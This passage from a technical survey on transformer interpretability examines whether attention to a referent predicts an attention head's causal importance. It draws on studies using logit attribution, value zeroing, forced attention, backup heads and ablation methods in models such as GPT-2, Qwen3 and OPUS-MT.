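Head A would rank higher on an attention metric, but head B ranks higher on LOCOS. The second factor is about 16 for head B (1.3 / 0.08) and about zero for head A.

LOCOS also compares contributions from the needle with those from the rest of the text, which Gema and colleagues call a spatial contrast. If *K* is the set of the needle's *k* tokens and *n* the number of tokens in view, the contrast at one step of the answer is

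$$\Delta = \sum_{j \in K}\phi_j \;-\; \frac{k}{n-k}\sum_{j \notin K}\phi_j$$

The fraction scales the rest of the text down to the length of the needle. A head's score is its average contrast over all steps where the model writes a correct answer token. A head that raises the answer equally from every position scores zero, since its effect does not depend on the needle.

In the paper's worked example, which uses invented numbers, a 12-token needle in a 3,000-token text contributes 4.7 to the answer's logit. The other 2,988 tokens together contribute 58.3, or 0.23 when scaled to 12 tokens, so the contrast is about 4.5. The contrast can therefore be high even when the needle supplies only about 7% of the head's total contribution. A high contrast means that a needle token contributes much more than an average token elsewhere, so the measure is closer to an attention ratio than to a raw mass.

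To test the selected heads, Gema and colleagues replaced each head's query vector with a fixed average. The head still writes an output, but its attention no longer depends on the content at the query position. Ordinary mean ablation replaces the head's output instead. They measured the damage with ROUGE-L, which compares the model's answer with the correct one and is 1 for a perfect match. Qwen3-8B scored 0.401 before any ablation.

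| Heads chosen by | ROUGE-L after ablating 5 heads | After ablating 50 heads |
|---|---|---|
| LOCOS | 0.321 | 0.000 |
| Copying rule on ordinary needles | 0.406 | 0.292 |
| Copying rule on NoLiMa | 0.428 | 0.337 |

Ablating random heads never brought the score below 0.358. The damage from ablating the LOCOS heads was fairly specific to retrieval, since recall of memorised facts and simple arithmetic stayed close to normal. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts from a long text, ablating these heads cut Qwen3-8B's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.08. But in both Gemma-3 models and in OLMo-3.1-32B, ablating heads chosen by the copying rule lowered MuSiQue accuracy more than ablating the LOCOS heads did.

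One objection is that the test is circular. If LOCOS picks heads that raise the answer's score, disturbing them might lower that score whether or not they retrieve anything. Gema and colleagues therefore ablated the heads with the most negative LOCOS scores, which they say raise the answer's score mainly from outside the needle, and ROUGE-L stayed near its original level. This result only partly answers the objection, because a head can also score negative by attending to the needle and suppressing the answer, as negative name movers do. Ablating such a head should not lower ROUGE-L, so the control would be stronger without those heads.

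### The same contrast without the writing part

LOCOS differs from the copying rule in more than its use of logit contributions. It drops the requirement that the attended token match the written one, adds up all the needle's tokens instead of taking the most attended position, and compares the needle with other text. Gema and colleagues isolated the writing part with a control that keeps the spatial contrast but replaces each logit contribution with the attention weight alone:

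$$\Delta_{\text{att}} = \sum_{j \in K}\alpha_{qj} \;-\; \frac{k}{n-k}\sum_{j \notin K}\alpha_{qj}$$

This is the attention mass on the needle minus the average mass on a stretch of the same length elsewhere. The results vary by model:

| Model | Heads ablated | ROUGE-L, LOCOS heads | ROUGE-L, attention-only heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 0.000 | 0.148 |
| Qwen3-32B | 50 | 0.077 | 0.346 |
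| Gemma-3-27B | 20 | 0.369 | 0.118 |

Ablating the heads LOCOS picked also did more damage in Gemma-3-12B than ablating those picked by attention alone. The two methods were about equal in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, ablating 20 or 50 heads did more damage when they were picked by attention alone, although LOCOS was better at picking the first few.

For Qwen3-8B, more than half of the improvement over the copying rule comes from a better attention score, and the rest comes from measuring what heads write. With NoLiMa as the data for both methods, 50 heads chosen by the copying rule leave ROUGE-L at 0.337. The control, which contrasts attention only, reduces it to 0.148, and also measuring what heads write reduces it to zero. The main comparison with the copying rule therefore understates how useful attention is.

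The main reason to score what a head writes, as well as where it attends, is that this makes the search more reliable. LOCOS was the only method whose top 50 heads reduced ROUGE-L to about 0.1 or less in all six models. An attention-only score works well when most heads that attend to the needle also write something useful from it, but a researcher cannot tell from attention alone whether this is true of a new model.

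Gema and colleagues also prove that the two contrasts agree, up to a constant, for a head whose second factor is the same at every position. Their example, literal copying, only partly fits this condition, because a copying head raises "Mary" from positions that hold "Mary" and other words from other positions, so its second factor varies. The constant can also differ between heads and can be negative, so two heads with equal attention contrasts may still have very different LOCOS scores.

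### Effects that pass through later layers

A logit contribution measures only the direct route from a head to the output. It treats the vector the head writes as if it reached the end of the model unchanged, but later heads and layers may read, transform or remove it.

Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, found a clear case of removal in a four-layer model. A head in the first layer writes a vector that remains through the second layer. Six of the eight heads in the third layer then write in the opposite direction, together typically removing about 90.7% of the vector. When the researchers prevented those six heads from reading the first-layer head's output, most of the removal stopped.

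This makes the first head's logit contribution misleading. The model completes "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the" with "bottom", and the head appears to favour "bottom" over "top". But its contribution stayed the same when Janiak and colleagues replaced its input with unrelated text, so the head wasn't using the sentence to choose the answer. They recommend testing many prompts with different answers and adding activation patching, which also measures indirect effects.

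The opposite error is to miss a head that affects the answer only through other heads. In the indirect-object circuit, four heads that Wang and colleagues call S-inhibition heads change the queries of the name movers, making them attend to "Mary" rather than the first "John". An S-inhibition head can do this without writing anything in the direction of "Mary". A head may also write a vector that favours the answer only after a later layer transforms it.

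Gema and colleagues tried to correct for later layers in Gemma-3-27B with a tuned lens, a learned linear map that estimates how a vector in an earlier layer will affect the output. With this correction, LOCOS nearly matched the attention-only score when many heads were ablated, but became worse at choosing the first few heads to ablate. The direct route therefore doesn't fully explain why the attention-only score did better in this model.

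They also patched single heads in two other models and compared the ten most important heads with the top ten from LOCOS. Only two heads were on both lists in Qwen3-8B, and three in Gemma-3-12B. In Gemma-3-12B, the LOCOS list included several first-layer heads that the patching list did not. Later layers could be cancelling these heads' contributions, as with Janiak and colleagues' head, or other heads could be making up for their loss.

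### Information stored at other tokens

The second factor depends on the residual stream at the attended position, which by the middle layers can contain information from other positions. For example, the S-inhibition heads give the second "John" an average weight of 0.51, but much of what they pass on is the position of the first "John". Earlier heads have already copied this information from the first mention to the second.

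Wang and colleagues replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from altered prompts to separate the kinds of information the heads pass on. The correct name normally leads by 3.55 in logits. This lead fell to −0.99 when the position information was wrong, so the model preferred the wrong name, and to 1.77 when only the name information was wrong. An annotator who labelled the first "John" as the source of this information would count the heads as attending to the wrong token, even though they retrieve what they need.

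Information can also collect at tokens with little meaning of their own. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth et al., 2023) used prompts of the form "I thought this movie was incredible, I enjoyed it. Conclusion: This movie is". In GPT-2 small, some heads copy the positive or negative sentiment to the last "movie", and later heads read it from there as well as from "incredible" and "enjoyed". If only "incredible" and "enjoyed" count as the correct referent, attention to "movie" counts as an error.

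The model behaved similarly on real film reviews. When a direction in the residual stream that represents sentiment was removed at every position, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. It lost 36% when the direction was removed only at commas. An analysis that excludes all punctuation as default tokens would therefore discard some of the positions that the model uses.

Other work supports this but shows less about what models use. *LLM-Microscope* (2025) reports how well the preceding text can be reconstructed from the vector at a single token. In OPT, Phi and Llama models, determiners and punctuation gave the best reconstructions on average, and nouns were among the worst. However, a vector can contain recoverable information that no later head uses. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) comes closer to testing use by setting vectors to zero. In GPT-2, zeroing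 the vectors at periods in the first five layers harmed performance, which fits the idea that information about a sentence moves to its period in the early layers.

This mixing appears to be limited in any one layer. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) compares how much an attention layer brings in from other positions with how much a position keeps of its own vector. In models like BERT, the share from other positions was well below one half. But that vector already includes what earlier layers brought in. If each of 12 layers replaced a fifth of a position's content, about 7% of the original would remain.

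### Value zeroing

*Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) proposes a measure that takes value vectors into account without requiring an answer token. To find how much position *i* depends on position *j* in one layer, the method sets the value vectors at *j* to zero in all of the layer's heads and recomputes the layer's output at *i*. The queries and keys stay the same, so the attention weights don't change. The score is the cosine distance between the original output and the new one:

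$$C_{ij} = 1 - \cos\left(\tilde{x}_i,\; \tilde{x}_i^{\,\neg j}\right)$$

If *j* is an attention sink with a value vector near zero, removing that vector changes little, so the score is low no matter how much attention the sink receives. Deleting the token from the input would be a less precise test because it would also change the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights.

The paper tests the method on sentences in which one word determines the form of another. In "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", the word "pictures" determines that the verb is "do", not "does". The researchers masked the verb and measured how strongly several methods link the masked position to "pictures". They used the total score on the correct word, which corresponds to mean attention mass, and a rank-based measure called average precision.

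BERT chose the correct form in 96% of the sentences, but raw attention identified the correct word less well than random scores did on both measures. Multiplying each attention weight by the length of the transformed value vector improved the results considerably, and value zeroing did better still. These results compare whole layers, so they could have missed a single head that attends to "pictures". To study one head, a researcher could zero the value vector in that head alone.

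A high score on the correct word could mean only that a method matches human expectations. The paper therefore also measures how much replacing each input word with a blank lowers the probability of the correct verb form. The table gives rank correlations for BERT before further training. The first column compares each method's score on the correct word, layer by layer, with how easily a classifier can read singular or plural from the masked position. The second compares each word's score, combined over all layers, with the effect of blanking out that word.

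| Method | Correlation with readable information | Correlation with the effect of blanking |
|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Attention times value length | 0.52 | 0.19 |
| Value zeroing | 0.65 | 0.26 |

Value zeroing has the highest correlation in both columns, but 0.26 is still low. The experiments cover only models that read in both directions, such as BERT and RoBERTa.

The score also has no sign, because it measures how much the output changes but not in which direction. Applied to single heads in GPT-2 small, value zeroing could give "Mary" a high score for both a name mover, which raises the logit of "Mary", and a negative name mover, which lowers it. Only the logit contribution would distinguish the two. But value zeroing doesn't require specifying the answer in advance, so it can also detect a head that writes information for later layers, such as the position that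 the S-inhibition heads pass on.

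## Whether attention to the referent predicts causal importance

A head can have a high mean attention mass on the antecedents of pronouns even if the model doesn't use that head to find them. Inferring this use from the attention mass takes several steps, and each of them can fail.

| Step | How it can fail |
|---|---|
| The referent's position holds the information the model needs | Earlier heads have copied the information to another token |
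| The head writes something helpful from that position | It writes nothing relevant, or lowers the score of the right answer, as negative name movers do |
| The answer depends on what the head writes | Later layers remove it, or other heads supply the same information |
| The head helps because it attends to the referent | It helps by attending to other tokens, or at other query positions |

A score such as LOCOS measures what a head writes, but only an intervention can show whether the model's answers depend on that output. A head that doesn't attend to the referent can still affect those answers.

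### The dispute over attention as explanation

*Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) recounts a 2019 debate about whether attention predicts causal importance. Jain and Wallace showed that very different attention weights could lead to the same prediction. Serrano and Smith found that attention weights correlated only weakly with gradient-based measures of importance, and that removing highly attended tokens often changed little. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied that an explanation can be plausible (it makes sense to people) without being faithful (it reflects how the model reached its decision). Strong attention from "her" to "Mary" is a plausible explanation, but showing that it is also faithful takes an intervention. Jain and Wallace's result doesn't rule out faithfulness, because a model can depend on its actual weights even if other weights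 would have given the same answer.

### Forcing heads to attend to an antecedent

In *Analyzing the Attention Heads for Pronoun Disambiguation in Context-aware Machine Translation Models*, Mąka, Semerci and colleagues (2024) altered the attention between pronouns and their antecedents. The German translation of "it" depends on the gender of the antecedent, which may be in an earlier sentence. They tested OPUS-MT, a small English-to-German model, on 12,000 passages from film subtitles. For each passage, the model scored several translations that differed only in the pronoun, and it was correct if the right one got the highest score. A version that also read the previous sentence was correct in 78.4% of cases.

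OPUS-MT has 144 heads, 48 of each type. Encoder heads attend within the English text, decoder heads attend within the German text, and cross-attention heads attend from the German text to the English. The name e-2-8 stands for head 8 in layer 2 of the encoder, and names with *c* and *d* work the same way for the other two types. Mąka and colleagues measured each head's average attention along the connections that could help with the pronoun:

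- from the English pronoun to its English antecedent (encoder)
- from the German pronoun to the English pronoun, or to the English antecedent (cross-attention)
- from the German pronoun to the German antecedent, either at the step where the model predicts the antecedent or at the next step, where it reads it as input (decoder)

For the German pronoun, the query position is the step at which the model predicts the pronoun. If a referent had several tokens, Mąka and colleagues used the largest attention weight among them, so their measure equals mean attention mass only for single-token referents.

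They also correlated each head's attention in a passage with whether the model was correct on that passage. This correlation is a useful hint, but it can't replace an intervention. A head that gives the antecedent the same weight in every passage has no correlation with success, even if the model depends on it heavily. A correlation can also arise because some passages are easier for both the head and the rest of the model.

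For the intervention, they chose a total weight *C* for the referent and calculated the score that would produce it. If *R* is the set of referent tokens and |*R*| their number, every referent token gets the new score

$$\tilde{s}_j = \ln\left(\frac{C}{|R|\,(1-C)}\sum_{k \notin R} e^{s_k}\right), \qquad j \in R$$

The other tokens' scores stay the same. The exponentiated scores of the referent tokens then sum to *C*/(1 − *C*) times the sum for all other tokens, so the softmax gives the referent a total attention weight of exactly *C*.

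In the row for "Mary saw John and she", the exponentiated scores of the four tokens other than "Mary" sum to 12.11. The score for "Mary" would have to rise from 3 to 7.09 to give that token a weight of 0.99, or fall to −2.10 to give it a weight of 0.01.

Mąka and colleagues set each head's attention along each connection, *C*, to 0.01 and to 0.99 and measured the change in accuracy. For OPUS-MT they also tried 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75, and accuracy mostly moved in one direction as *C* increased. The head's value and output matrices stay the same, so the experiment changes how much the head attends to each token but not how it transforms the information from that token.

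However, it does change the weights on all the other tokens. When the weight on "Mary" falls to 0.01, the weight on "John" rises from 0.230 to 0.604. A loss of accuracy could therefore come from more attention to the wrong person instead of less attention to the right one. A second experiment makes this less likely. Mąka and colleagues spread a head's attention evenly over all tokens, which doesn't favor a wrong one, and the results matched those at 0.01. They also disregarded gains at 0.01 and losses at 0.99. The losses could come from taking attention away from other useful tokens.

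### Six groups of heads

The results fall into six groups. A head can belong to different groups for different connections.

| Group | Attends to the referent | Accuracy at 0.01 | Accuracy at 0.99 | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irrelevant | no | unchanged | unchanged | plays no part in the task |
| Attending, fully responsive | yes | falls | rises | helps, and could help more |
| Attending, negatively responsive | yes | falls | unchanged | already helps as much as it can |
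| Attending, positively responsive | yes | unchanged | rises | attends too weakly in some cases, while other heads support the correct answers |
| Attending, non-responsive | yes | unchanged | unchanged | probably serves another task |
| Non-attending, positively responsive | no | unchanged | rises | could help, but the model doesn't use it this way |

Attention was a good predictor of importance for d-6-4, the most important head. This head attends from the German pronoun to the German antecedent, and its attention had the highest correlation with success, above 0.3 in every version of OPUS-MT. Forcing that attention down to 0.01 lowered accuracy by more than 10 points, and forcing it up to 0.99 raised accuracy by more than 5.

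Attention to the referent predicted causal importance poorly in cross-attention. Six heads stood out for their attention from the German pronoun to the English one, but only c-5-1 and, to a lesser extent, c-5-2 responded to the intervention. Attention alone would not have distinguished them from the other four. The English word "it" doesn't reveal the gender of a German noun, so c-5-1 probably helps because earlier layers have already brought information about the antecedent to the position of "it".

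Head e-2-8 is an example of the opposite error. It hardly attended from the English pronoun to its antecedent, but accuracy rose by up to 2 points when Mąka and colleagues made it do so. Ranking the encoder heads by attention would reasonably have put e-6-1 first, since its attention did matter, but would have missed e-2-8.

The larger NLLB-200, which translates between many languages, gave similar results. In its English-to-French test, at least four encoder heads attended from the pronoun to its antecedent, but forcing them to attend to it more strongly did not raise accuracy. This is weaker evidence than the German result, because the model was already right in almost 92% of cases and had less room to improve. In the German test, head d-10-6 did not attend to the antecedent, but forcing it to do so raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points.

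### Training a head to attend more

A forced weight of 0.99 is artificial, since the researcher specifies where the antecedent is. Mąka and colleagues therefore tested whether a head could learn to attend to the antecedent by itself. They trained only the query and key parameters of one head at a time, using about 8,300 examples from a different source. The table shows the results for the version of OPUS-MT that reads one previous sentence. The unmodified model's accuracy was 78.4%.

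| Head | Attends from the German pronoun to | Forced to 0.99 | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| d-6-4 | the German antecedent, where the model predicts it | 83.5% | 82.1% |
| d-6-6 | the German antecedent, where the model predicts it | 81.2% | 80.0% |
| d-6-7 | the German antecedent, where the model reads it | 81.2% | 80.7% |
| c-5-1 | the English pronoun | 80.8% | 80.7% |

Training produced most of the gain that forcing did, and general translation quality stayed about the same. Since training changed only the queries and keys, the improvement must come from where the head attends. In the version that reads three previous sentences, d-6-4 gained 7.2 points from forcing but only 3.0 from training. The training data contained few antecedents more than one sentence away, which may explain the difference.

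The gains from different heads were mostly additive. When Mąka and colleagues forced two heads at once, the joint gain was always at least 70% of the sum of their separate gains. This shows that the heads can help in partly different ways, but it doesn't show how well the model performs without one of them.

All of these tests gave the model the correct German translation of the earlier sentences and asked it to rank finished translations. A model that writes its own translation may already have chosen the wrong noun, and attention to that noun would then help less.

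### Backup name movers

Removing GPT-2 small's three name mover heads has surprisingly little effect on its answers in the indirect-object task. When Wang and colleagues replaced all three with their average outputs, the correct name's lead over the wrong one fell by only 5%, from about 3.56 logits to 3.4.

They then looked for heads that had started to affect the output directly and selected the eight with the strongest effect, which they called backup name movers. In the intact model, four of these already behaved much like name movers. Of the other four, two attended equally to both names and copied them, one attended more to the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to follow the subjects of clauses. Attention in the intact model would therefore have revealed about half of the backups.

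The small loss is consistent with the large effects that Wang and colleagues found for the name movers with path patching. Path patching changed only the direct route to the output, so later heads could not compensate. Suppose a head adds 3.0 logits to the correct name's lead and, when it is ablated, backup heads add 2.8. Path patching gives an effect of 3.0, which is what the head contributes in normal operation, while ablation gives 0.2, which is how much worse the model would do without it.

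A single ablation can therefore understate a head's role. In the extreme case, two heads do the same job and either is enough. Performance then drops only when both are removed, so ablating one head at a time would make it seem that neither matters. Testing every combination isn't feasible, because even the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit form about 67 million subsets. They searched for damaging combinations instead and found some for which the circuit's lead differed from the full model's by up to 3.09 logits. Their account of the task therefore left out heads that the model can use.

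They suggested that backups form because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network so that the model learns to work without them, but they did not test this.

*The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports similar compensation on another task. In each of several models, the researchers picked the five heads with the highest induction scores, a form of mean attention mass, and ablated these heads, the other heads in a larger connected group, or the whole group. In four models, the five heads mattered on their own, and the effects of removing the two parts separately added up to much more than the effect of removing both. This is expected if the parts depend on each other, since removing either one disrupts the computation. GPT-2 medium and GPT-2 large instead showed extreme compensation. A high attention score can thus identify heads that perform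 the right operation without showing how much a particular model would lose if they were removed.

### Better language models without a coreference head

Backup heads still attend to names. Deshpande and Narasimhan (2020), in *Guiding Attention for Self-Supervised Learning with Transformers*, tested whether a language model needs any head that attends to antecedents. They trained versions of RoBERTa, which learns to fill in masked words, with an added penalty on attention that departs from a fixed pattern. For a head with attention matrix *H* and a preset pattern *P*, the penalty is the sum of the squared differences between their entries:

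$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{attn}} = \sum_{i,j}\left(H_{ij} - P_{ij}\right)^2$$

In each layer, one guided head had to attend to the next token, one to the previous token, and the other guided heads to the first token. The penalty's weight shrank to zero during training, so the heads could change later. The researchers then measured top-1 accuracy with Clark and colleagues' coreference test and reported the result for the best head in each 12-layer model. They ran the test on an annotated corpus and on artificial examples that included a distracting second sentence.

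| Model | Prediction error | Best head, corpus | Best head, artificial sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 11.0 | 50% | 27% |
| Ordinary training | 2.47 | 68% | 87% |
| Half of the heads guided | 2.29 | 28% | 84% |
| All heads guided | 2.31 | 21% | 0% |

Both guided models predicted masked words better than the ordinary model, although their best heads did much worse on the corpus than the ordinary model's best head, and worse even than an untrained model's. The half-guided model still had a head that was right on 84% of the artificial sentences, so only the fully guided model clearly lacks a good coreference head. Its score of zero on those sentences is partly a result of the design, because the antecedent was never the word directly before the pronoun.

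The result shows that a model can predict words well without a head that has high top-1 accuracy on antecedents, but the fully guided model may still resolve pronouns by attending to antecedents. Information can travel from a name to a pronoun in several steps through neighbouring tokens, or through small attention weights that never rank first. The prediction error is also an average over all masked words, and most of them can be guessed without knowing who "she" is. Deshpande and Narasimhan would have needed to test the models' answers about pronouns to rule out a loss in the ability to resolve them.

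### Evidence from variable binding in code

In other studies, heads with high attention to the referent were causally important. Llama-3.1-8B failed the needle test almost completely when researchers masked its QRHeads, which they had selected by attention mass. Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, found a smaller effect in code, where the correct referent is unambiguous. They masked the eight heads with the highest mean attention mass from each use of a variable to its definition, then asked the models to fill in a missing variable name. As a control, they masked eight random heads.

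| Model and language | All heads | Top 8 masked | Random 8 masked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, Python | 33.5% | 26.5% | 29.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, JavaScript | 30.4% | 27.1% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, Python | 89.0% | 85.3% | 88.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, JavaScript | 86.1% | 82.1% | 86.2% |

In all four cases, masking the top heads lowered accuracy by about 3 to 4 points more than masking random heads. The consistency is encouraging, but the control is weak. For Llama on Python, masking random heads lowered accuracy by 4.0 points, compared with 7.0 for the top heads. Zhao and Du give one control figure per case, with no range over repeated draws and no matching by layer, so it is hard to tell how unusual a 3-point difference is. Masking whole heads also doesn't show that attention to the definition was responsible for the loss.

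Zhao and Du also fine-tuned the models with an objective that rewards the top eight heads for attending more to a variable's definition than to distracting tokens. Llama's accuracy on Python rose to 36.2%, compared with 34.3% after ordinary fine-tuning. But it reached 35.1% with an objective that only sharpened attention, without specifying where it should go. Directing attention to the definition therefore added at most about 1.1 points beyond sharpening alone, out of the 2.7 gained over the original model. The training also changed other parts of the model, so this is less direct evidence than Mąka and colleagues' training of a single head's queries and keys.

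### Confident heads

A head's concentration on any one token can also predict its importance. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, defined a head's confidence as its largest attention weight, averaged over query positions and ignoring the symbol that ends a sentence:

$$\text{confidence}(h) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\, \alpha^{(h)}_{ij}$$

A head's confidence, its largest attention weight averaged over query positions, can be computed without identifying the referent. If the referent is a single token and both measures are averaged over the same query positions, mean attention mass can't exceed confidence, because the referent can't receive more than the largest weight.

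Voita et al. (2019) compared the confidence of attention heads, defined as their average largest attention weight, with their importance in the encoders of translation models. They measured importance with layer-wise relevance propagation, which traces the score of the model's top prediction back through the network and assigns a share to each head. The two measures agreed reasonably well. However, many of the confident and important heads attended to the previous or next word, with an average largest weight above 0.8, so their importance is not evidence that the model uses confident heads to find referents.

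The one clear exception was the most important head in the first layer, which had low confidence but attended to the rarest word in the sentence. In the model trained on film subtitles, it gave that word the most attention in 66% of sentences that contained a word outside the 500 most common. If the rarest word were treated as the referent, top-1 accuracy would reveal this head's role better than mean attention mass.

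Relevance propagation doesn't show what happens when a head is removed, so Voita and colleagues also removed heads. They multiplied each head's output by a gate and continued training with a penalty on open gates. In the subtitle model, removing 44 of the 48 encoder heads lowered BLEU, a measure of how closely a translation matches a reference, by only 0.25 points. With 17 heads left, the encoder still had heads for every function they had identified, including attention to neighbouring words and to grammatically related ones. Because the encoder could adapt while it lost heads, this shows which functions a model keeps when it has few heads, not how much the original model depended on each one.

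### Errors in the ablation itself

An implementation mistake can also make an ablation give a wrong answer. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found one in existing code for GPT-2 small. Each layer places the outputs of its 12 heads side by side and multiplies them by an output matrix, which mixes them. Removing one head requires setting its section to zero before this multiplication. The faulty code zeroed the section after the multiplication, when every section already contained contributions from all 12 heads.

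Suppose a layer has two heads that produce the numbers *a* and *b*, and the output matrix turns them into *a* + *b* and *a* − *b*. Removing the first head correctly means setting *a* to zero, which leaves *b* and −*b*. Setting *a* + *b* to zero instead leaves 0 and *a* − *b*, so both heads still have an effect.

Huang compared the two methods on a copying task. The model reads four words and a full stop, then the first three words again, and has to continue with the fourth. Across the 144 heads, the effects found with the faulty method had almost no correlation with the correct ones (*r* = 0.057), and the two lists of the five most important heads had no head in common. A lack of correlation between attention and the faulty effects would therefore not show that attention fails to predict causal importance.

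Huang measured the effect of ablations by the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer, because accuracy can miss these effects. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of the copying examples right and none of the arithmetic problems that Huang used as a second task. An ablation can't lower an accuracy of zero, and when accuracy is near 100%, it can make the model much less certain without changing its top answer. The log probability can fall in both cases.

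Huang used this measure to select the five most important heads on half of the copying examples, then tested them on the other half. Ablating one of them lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, which means its probability fell by about a third. The average drop was 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random draws of five heads had as large an effect as the selected ones.

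The selected heads' effect might still not be specific to copying. They had a larger effect on copying than on arithmetic, but the difference was not clearly greater than for random heads (*p* = 0.078), and the evidence was weaker in a larger run (*p* = 0.274). Three of the five heads are in the first layer, so they can't work as induction heads, which need information from an earlier layer. They may matter because many later heads use their output. A researcher who expected the most important heads on this task to attend to the copied word could therefore wrongly conclude that attention has no predictive value.

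Testing selected heads on a different task is a stricter check. In *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026) selected eight heads by their causal effect on prompts that contained two symbols in varying numbers. They then tested the heads on ordinary sentences, where the model had to decide which of two states was supported by more reports. Ablating the eight heads lowered accuracy by 8.2 points, compared with 0.8 for random sets of the same size from the same layers. A similar test for heads selected by attention would show whether their effect carries over to new material.

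### Does the head matter, or its attention to the referent?

Ablating a head removes everything it does, so even a well-controlled result can't show that the head matters because it attends to the referent. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) ranks heads in Pythia models by how much ablating each one changes the probability of the correct token. Many of the highest-ranked heads, especially early in training, attended from every position to the first token, so their importance didn't come from finding a referent.

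Narrower interventions leave part of the head intact:

| Intervention | What it tests |
|---|---|
| Ablate the head's output | Whether the model needs the head |
| Change only the query and key matrices | Whether it matters where the head attends |
| Force or block the attention to the referent | Whether attention to the referent matters |
| Replace the query with one from another input | Whether the head's attention determines the answer |

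*Start Making Sense(s)* uses the second method for heads that attend to disambiguating words. The researchers set a head's query and key matrices to zero or reset them to their values from the first training step. The head keeps its trained value and output matrices but loses what it has learned about where to attend. If accuracy falls as much as when the whole head is removed, accuracy probably depends on the head's learned attention pattern. If accuracy hardly falls, the head may contribute something that doesn't depend on attending to the right word.

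Replacing the query gives the most specific evidence, because the researcher can predict a particular new answer, not just a loss of accuracy. In *How VLMs Plan What's Next*, Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2026) used this method on Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that reads text and images. They showed it a row of panels, each with a shape and a letter, and asked for the letter inside a given shape. They then replaced the queries of 32 heads at the last token with queries from a run in which the answer was in a different panel. In 74.0% of cases, the model gave the letter that its own image showed in that other panel. It never did so when they replaced the queries of 32 random heads from the same layers. General damage to the model would not have produced the letter from one specific panel.

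Gandikota and colleagues had selected these 32 heads by their causal effect. Earlier work had ranked heads by their attention to the part of a comic strip the model was describing, and 23 of the 32 were among the top 100 in that ranking. Random selection from the model's 1,152 heads would have put only about three there. Ranking by attention therefore picked out most of the right heads, but intervening on all 100 worked less well. Replacing their queries moved the answer to the other panel in 64.2% of cases. Replacing the heads' values with those from the other image made the model give that image's letter in 93.7% of cases with the 32 heads and 50.0% with the 100. The two sets were selected using different tasks as well as different methods, and describing comics involves more than reading letters.

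The same experiment shows how an intervention on attention can miss heads that matter. When Gandikota and colleagues blocked the 32 heads from attending to the image, the model still answered 88.2% of questions correctly. It could get the letter from tokens between the name of the shape and the end of the prompt, which had also received it from the image. With both routes blocked, the model answered only 2.6% correctly. Yet it answered 95.1% correctly when only the token that names the shape and these heads at the last token could attend to the image. Blocking only the heads' attention would therefore have made them seem nearly unnecessary, although they can retrieve almost every answer.
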